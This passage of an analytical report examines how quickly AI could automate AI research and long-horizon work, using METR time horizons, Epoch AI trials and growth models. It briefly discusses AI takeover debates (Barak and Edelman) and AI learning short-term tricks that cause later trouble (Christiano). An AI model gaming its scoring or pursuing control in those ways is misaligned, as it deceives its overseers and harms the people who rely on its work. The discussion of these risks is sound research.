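Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But the estimates rest on limited data, and several things could slow progress, including shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take three months or more.

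The most relevant case here is the one in which people still do some of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research much like Jones and Tonetti's middle case, in which the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Progress can still accelerate without limit in this model, but only if AI labor grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas and the human share shrinks fast enough that it doesn't hold back the rest of the research.

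Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each condition, and both returns have to be above 1 for an explosion to occur. The estimates are 1.07 for the supply of AI labor and 3.45 for the shrinking human share. Both are very uncertain, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations.

Tadepalli derived the return of 3.45 from the growth of METR's time horizons, assuming that AI will keep taking over longer tasks at the recent pace. If AI never got past short-horizon tasks, the human share would stop shrinking and this return would be zero instead. The feedback loop could then raise the pace of research for a while, but it could not keep speeding itself up.

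The temporary gain could still be large. With a fixed human share, research labor in Tadepalli's model has the same ceiling as output in the CES formula. Greenblatt's formula can convert that into a ceiling on the speed of research, if computing power for experiments stays on its old path. The table gives the results, including those for Tadepalli's σ of 0.61.

| Share of research tasks left to people | Fastest possible research, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
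|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 2.7 times |
| 20% | 3.5 times | 5.9 times | 9.7 times |
| 5% | 11 times | 27 times | 68 times |

If AI took over only coding, and coding was half the job, research could go at most 2.1 times faster with σ at 0.5. METR's estimate of AI's contribution is already close to that, so if it is right, AI is either nearing the limit of what faster coding can do or already helping with much more than code. The figures in the bottom row are less reliable because they depend on researchers being able to keep making good use of the same computing power however fast they work.

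In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) concluded that the measured feedback from AI capabilities to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself in September 2026. They calculated that for it to do so, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated that the gain per point since coding agents arrived was 9%, though they thought it had been rising.

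They also expect AI to help most with the parts of research that are quick to check, which could produce a burst of progress that then stalls. By Amdahl's law, if only half of a model's training cost comes from processes whose improvements AI can test quickly, even making those processes free would only halve the total. Some of the quick improvements also have a limit. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

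### Which bottlenecks the evidence rules out

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits the feedback loop into three steps and uses METR's findings to assess each. Davidson concludes that better models now add much more research labor than expected, and that this labor has increased total research effort more than some economists thought it could. The last step, from research effort to better models, looks only slightly stronger than before, because part of the recent progress came from research becoming easier, for example through gains from reinforcement learning.

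The evidence on the middle step is most relevant to bottlenecks. Some economists argued that faster researchers would make little difference without faster growth in computing power. If progress has roughly doubled and only labor sped up, that view is wrong. Davidson thinks METR's findings don't rule out that a shortage of computing power could start to matter later, which always seemed more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so developers might not find them without ever larger training runs.

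Davidson's argument assumes that the growth of computing power did not accelerate. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic greatly increased the computing power available for experiments, the doubling is much weaker evidence against a strong bottleneck, because both inputs grew faster.

Neither reading is much evidence about the bottleneck in human judgment. People were still choosing most of the research directions while the pace of progress doubled, so a shortage of good choices can't have been strictly limiting research to the old pace. But companies may have had a backlog of promising ideas that nobody had time to test, which would let faster coding speed up research for a year or two. After that, the supply of new ideas would matter more. Nobody outside the companies knows how long such a backlog would last. Davidson expects that even without a self-sustaining acceleration, fully automated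 AI research would go two to three times faster than today's, but full automation would include choosing what to study.

### Fields with slower experiments

AI research is unusually easy to speed up because most of its experiments run on computers. Suppose a researcher spends a week designing and coding an experiment and another week running it. If AI cuts the first week to a day, each experiment takes 8 days instead of 14, so the researcher can do 1.75 times as many.

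Now suppose a team at the appliance company is developing a longer-lasting coating for heating elements. The engineers also spend a week designing each test, but the samples then spend six months in a furnace. Cutting the design work to a day shortens each round by only about 3%.

AI could help the team more by reducing the number of rounds. If it read everything published on coatings and suggested better candidates, the team might need three rounds instead of five and finish in a year and a half instead of two and a half. Whether AI can do this depends on how well past results predict the next one. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can quickly test changes to their own software, while progress in biology may depend on feedback that is slower, less reliable or more expensive.

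AI companies can also expand their experiments unusually fast. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. A hospital can't quadruple its patients every year, and a materials laboratory would struggle to quadruple its furnaces. If researchers in these fields became three times as productive, they would soon be waiting for patients or equipment, and the shortage that Davidson expects later in AI research would reach them much earlier.

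Faster AI research could also help other fields by producing better models. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help the rest of the economy. The narrow ones could improve faster while the broad ones kept improving at their old pace, especially if data for the broad ones were scarce. The coating team would benefit greatly from a model that could predict six months of wear from one week in the furnace, but to train and test it, developers would need records of many coatings that had already been through the full six months.

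## Whether AI could stay limited to short-horizon tasks

Most of the ceilings calculated so far assume that AI never learns long-horizon work. If AI learned to do such work within five years, including choosing the appliance company's next oven, most of the economy would never get near a ceiling. In the rerun of Davidson's growth model described earlier, AI limited to 80% of tasks still produced about 14 years of double-digit growth before the limit slowed it. The limit would matter much sooner in AI research, where faster coding alone can do little more than double the pace of research.

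### What METR found in November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's time horizons with much longer tasks and tasks that call for judgment. The best models' horizons have reached about a working week and double roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal.

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and drawing a straight line through the points. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate as a doubling every seven months. The table shows how long it would take for horizons to grow from a working week to much longer tasks at different doubling rates.

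| Growth of the time horizon | Time to reach one working year (2,000 hours) | Time to reach ten working years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 40 months | 63 months |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 20 months | 32 months |
| The next doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes 10% less time | 16 months | 22 months |

The results were much weaker on tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the evaluations useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. Faisal writes that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar".

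Neither test measures long-horizon work. A METR researcher can read a proposed evaluation and score it within a day, so designing one is a short-horizon task that needs judgment. AI therefore can't yet do all short-horizon tasks, let alone long ones. The update also includes too few judgment tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them.

### How far to trust the trend

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in its figures for how long tasks take people. METR averages the times of people who finished a task and uses an estimate if nobody did. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,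 so a measured horizon of one working week might really be two days or more than two weeks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also distort the doubling time.

Long tasks are also scarce. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or more. Once models can solve most of the tasks in a set, small choices in the analysis have a larger effect on their estimated horizons. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had lowered the estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. The November update has longer tasks, but most of its figures for how long people take are estimates.

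When METR fits a success curve to each model's results, it also assumes that making a task ten times longer always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early progress less impressive, but the growth from half an hour to a working week is outside that range.

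The data are of little help in predicting what happens next. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four reasonable models fit an earlier version of the data equally well but give very different forecasts. *METR Time Horizons* projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

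Another critique, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, argues that METR understates progress by requiring the same success rate at every task length. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so an AI could match them on year-long projects while succeeding less than half the time.

A more serious problem is that the trend may not apply to everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published on their own AI use. According to Faisal, Naam's figures for task length at an 80% success rate were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The estimates based on METR's chart were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

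Part of this difference may come from the method. Naam had to infer the longer horizons from a different index of AI capabilities. METR's 80% horizons are also less reliable than its 50% ones. METR explains that the curve it fits is so simple that a model can lower its 80% horizon by doing better on the hardest tasks. Some tasks that employees assign may also be impossible. If 15% are, an AI must succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. For an AI whose 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon, METR's formula implies that this alone cuts the measured 80% horizon to a fifth.

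That would still leave a six- to eightfold gap. Faisal says OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original ones. METR has found similar trends in other fields, but a critic in Transformer, an AI news site, replies that those tests share many of the same faults. The critic says that people often guessed how long the tasks take, that the tasks are unrealistic, and that developers train their models to do well on them.

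### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models regular jobs done by Epoch AI's staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

The next month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch AI employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

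Hong and colleagues argue that models can do well on tests and still fall short at real jobs, partly because tests often cover only work that is easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for a particular test. Epoch AI's jobs also require a model to gather context and use tools. When an Epoch AI researcher tried something similar in February, AI failed every task, but the researcher expected this to change by the end of the decade.

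Epoch AI's staff can judge most of this work soon after it is done. The trial is therefore further evidence that AI struggles with some short-horizon tasks, and it doesn't measure how well AI would make decisions whose results take years to appear.

### Why the limit might end soon

AI can already do very long projects if it can check its own progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave AI two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years. The AI wrote tests and then kept revising its code to do better on them. It completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work, with an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders to keep going. It made plenty of bad choices, but they rarely did lasting damage because it could keep revising the code.

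Greenblatt had expected AI's horizon on such easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but by March 2026 it seemed to be about 20 times as long. Partly because of this, Greenblatt raised the estimated chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

Some forecasters expect horizons to grow ever faster because only a limited number of skills separate short tasks from long ones. Suppose a one-day project requires 100 skills, a one-week project 110, a one-month project 113 and a one-year project 114. An AI that learns ten skills a year needs a year to go from one-day to one-week projects, less than four months to reach one-month projects, and about five more weeks to reach one-year projects.

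The weakness of this argument is that the last skills may be much harder to learn. If the 114th skill is judging what customers will want in three years, AI could be limited to one-month projects for a long time. People also have most skills to some degree, so there may be no point at which an AI has learned them all. And very long tasks are hard to time. Wiles took seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but most mathematicians would never have managed it.

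In her 2020 draft, Cotra gave four reasons why a transformative model might need shorter training horizons than her default. They were about how much compute training would take, but each also suggests how AI could learn long-horizon work without waiting years for every result.

Training can use early signs of long-term value instead of waiting for the final outcome. A chess program can learn that losing its queen is usually bad without finishing every game, and the appliance company could score product decisions by early orders if those predict later sales. AI can also carry out a long plan by combining short steps it has already learned, much as a company divides a project into smaller tasks. Skills from short tasks may carry over to long ones, and a model that already has most of the necessary skills may need only a few long examples. If one training example in a thousand lasts a week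 and the rest last a minute, the average example lasts only about 11 minutes.

How soon AI moves beyond short-horizon tasks depends most on whether its skills carry over, and the evidence is mixed. Greenblatt found that AI often has poor judgment, that judgment improves much more slowly than other abilities, and that good judgment in one field doesn't carry over well to others. On a difficult AI research task, AI made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, mainly because it was bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from matching the best researchers at using expensive experiments well. The improvement in designing evaluations is more encouraging, unless developers trained the models on similar tasks.

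Faster AI research could bring all of these changes forward. Cotra considers METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. But the doubling was on well-specified tasks. AI might become superhuman at those and still take much longer to learn how to choose products, because faster research doesn't shorten the time it takes for ovens to sell or fail.

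### Why it might last

Developers have far less to train on when results take years. Suppose a thousand companies share records of their major product decisions, each company makes one such decision a year, and the results of each decision take three years to appear. After the first three years, a developer would get a thousand results a year, while a coding model can go through a thousand tests in an afternoon. If the developer wants the AI to make its own decisions, learn from the results and try again, ten rounds would take 30 years, no matter how many computers the developer has.

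Luck also strongly affects the results. As calculated earlier, it takes about 150 decisions to show that someone who is right 60% of the time does better than a coin flip. An AI that learned from a few hundred results would learn many patterns that were only coincidences.

Using old records avoids the wait, and companies have made a great many decisions over the past century. But the records usually show only what happened to the option a company chose. If a company's new oven failed, they usually don't show whether the design it rejected would have done better. A model trained on old newspapers may also have memorized which products failed, so it can seem to have good judgment when it is only repeating known outcomes.

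People learn long-horizon work from very little feedback. An executive may see the results of only 20 major decisions in a whole career. People may get most of their judgment from other sources, such as reading, conversation and short tasks, in which case AI might learn the same way. If not, they have less judgment than their employers pay for, and AI needs to learn less to match them.

### Whether better strategists would win

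The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that AI will gain much less from long-term strategy than from short-term work. They were discussing whether AI could take control from people, and thought the relevant contest was between AI with long-term goals and people assisted by short-term AI. For example, they doubted that a company run entirely by AI would have a large advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

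Their main reason is that the world is hard to predict. A detailed weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple average does, but loses most of that advantage a few weeks ahead. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where many people react to one another. They also cite army entrance tests in Sweden, on which future chief executives and politicians tended to score lower than future doctors, lawyers and engineers.

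The test scores are weak evidence. If companies choose executives for charm, energy and connections as well as intelligence, the people they choose won't be the most intelligent, even if more intelligence would make them all better at the job. The comparison with weather is also weaker for strategies that don't rely on exact predictions. A company that builds up cash, skilled staff and good technology will be better prepared for most futures.

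Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that competition will push companies to train AI on longer-term results. Suppose a company wants AI to write code for its servers. It can have someone read and rate the code, or run the code and see how the business does. The second method probably produces better code. But an AI scored on the first day's results may learn tricks that look good for a day and cause trouble a month later. The company can then wait a month before scoring, and later perhaps a year.

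Christiano is probably right about the incentive, but each time the company extends the horizon, it has fewer and noisier results to train on. The company may do better to stop at a month and have people watch for problems that appear later.

Even if Barak and Edelman are right, the limits on growth in the earlier calculations might not last. These limits come from a shortage of people to do long-horizon work, and AI only has to match those people to remove the shortage. If nobody can predict the oven market three years ahead much better than a simple rule can, an AI that learns that rule is good enough. The company could then use a thousand copies of it to run a thousand product lines.

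People might still keep these decisions for other reasons. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would trust an AI chief executive, since boards already disagree about how good their human ones are. Laws might also require a person to be responsible. AI could then stay limited to short-horizon tasks even after the technical problem was solved, at least until companies that let AI decide began to take customers from those that didn't.

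### Where experienced people would come from

If the limit does last, the economy will need a steady supply of people who are good at long-horizon work, and most of them start with short tasks. The appliance company, for example, would not have hired its head of product straight from college to choose the next oven.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), by Ide, who also co-wrote the model of managers and AI workers described earlier, models this problem. In the model, people begin their careers as novices and later become experts. Novices do routine tasks for low pay and learn from the experts they work with. When machines do the routine tasks, fewer novices work with experts, and the next generation of experts knows less. Firms automate more than is good for the economy, partly because novices have no savings to pay for training that would benefit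 them.

The September 2025 version gives a formula for the annual growth this costs, in percentage points:

growth lost = 100 × (1+g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here a is the share of entry-level tasks that firms newly automate, and g is the growth rate before that automation, which Ide sets at 2%. The share of growth that comes from people passing on know-how is x = 65%. Each career stage lasts T = 20 years, and θ = 0.5 measures how much experts differ in skill.

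Automating 5% of entry-level tasks lowers annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35. Ide combines the larger reduction with a one-time productivity gain of 7% from AI. The slower growth cancels the gain within 20 years, and by 2100 output is 14% lower than it would have been without AI.

AI that did every short-horizon task could automate far more than 30% of entry-level work. If it automated all of that work (a = 100%), the formula implies that annual growth would fall by about 1.4 percentage points, to 0.6%. Ide's full model also allows for a worse outcome, a "learning breakdown" in which so few novices work with experts that growth eventually stops.

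These figures aren't forecasts. They leave out any effect of AI on innovation and are based on the assumption that firms use AI only to replace novices, not to help them. Ide does cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which employment fell by about 13% among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, but not among older workers in the same jobs. AI advisers could partly offset the loss by helping experts who learned too little as novices, but they could also give novices less reason to learn.

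If AI learns long-horizon work within five years, most of today's experts will still be working, and it will matter little that few novices are learning from them. If the limit lasts for 30 years, most of those experts will have retired. The appliance company could train successors by giving novices some tasks that AI could do faster, but a competitor could save money by hiring those people once they were trained instead of training its own.

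Companies would also have a growing incentive to automate long-horizon work if it remained scarce. As AI makes short tasks cheaper, long-horizon work makes up a larger share of labor costs, so an AI developer can earn more by automating it.

### How to tell which is happening

A direct test would have AI and experienced people make the same decisions before anyone knows the results, then compare how often each was right. A research funder, for example, could have both rank the same proposals, seal the rankings, and check several years later which projects succeeded. If AI were right 60% of the time and people 55%, the test would need about 1,500 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large funders receive enough proposals for this, but the AI in the test would be years out of date by the time the results arrived.

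Signs that could appear sooner are less conclusive. If METR's researchers start using evaluations designed by an AI that wasn't trained on that kind of task, skills are probably carrying over from work that computers can check. If new models keep getting much better at mathematics and code while their scores on Epoch AI's research tasks stay flat, that would be evidence against a short transition.

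Another indicator to watch is the gap between AI's horizons on tests and in everyday work, which Faisal reports has roughly tripled since June by Naam's figures. If the gap keeps growing, rapid progress on METR's tasks will be a poor guide to when AI will be ready to take over the rest. The gap should shrink if AI is learning to handle vague instructions and missing information, though that would still not prove that AI can make good decisions about the distant future.

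Pay may be the most useful economic sign of whether AI is still limited to short-horizon tasks. As long as long-horizon work is the bottleneck, pay for people who are good at it should rise relative to everyone else's. If their pay instead falls as companies start to let AI choose products and research projects, and the companies do just as well, the limit is probably ending.
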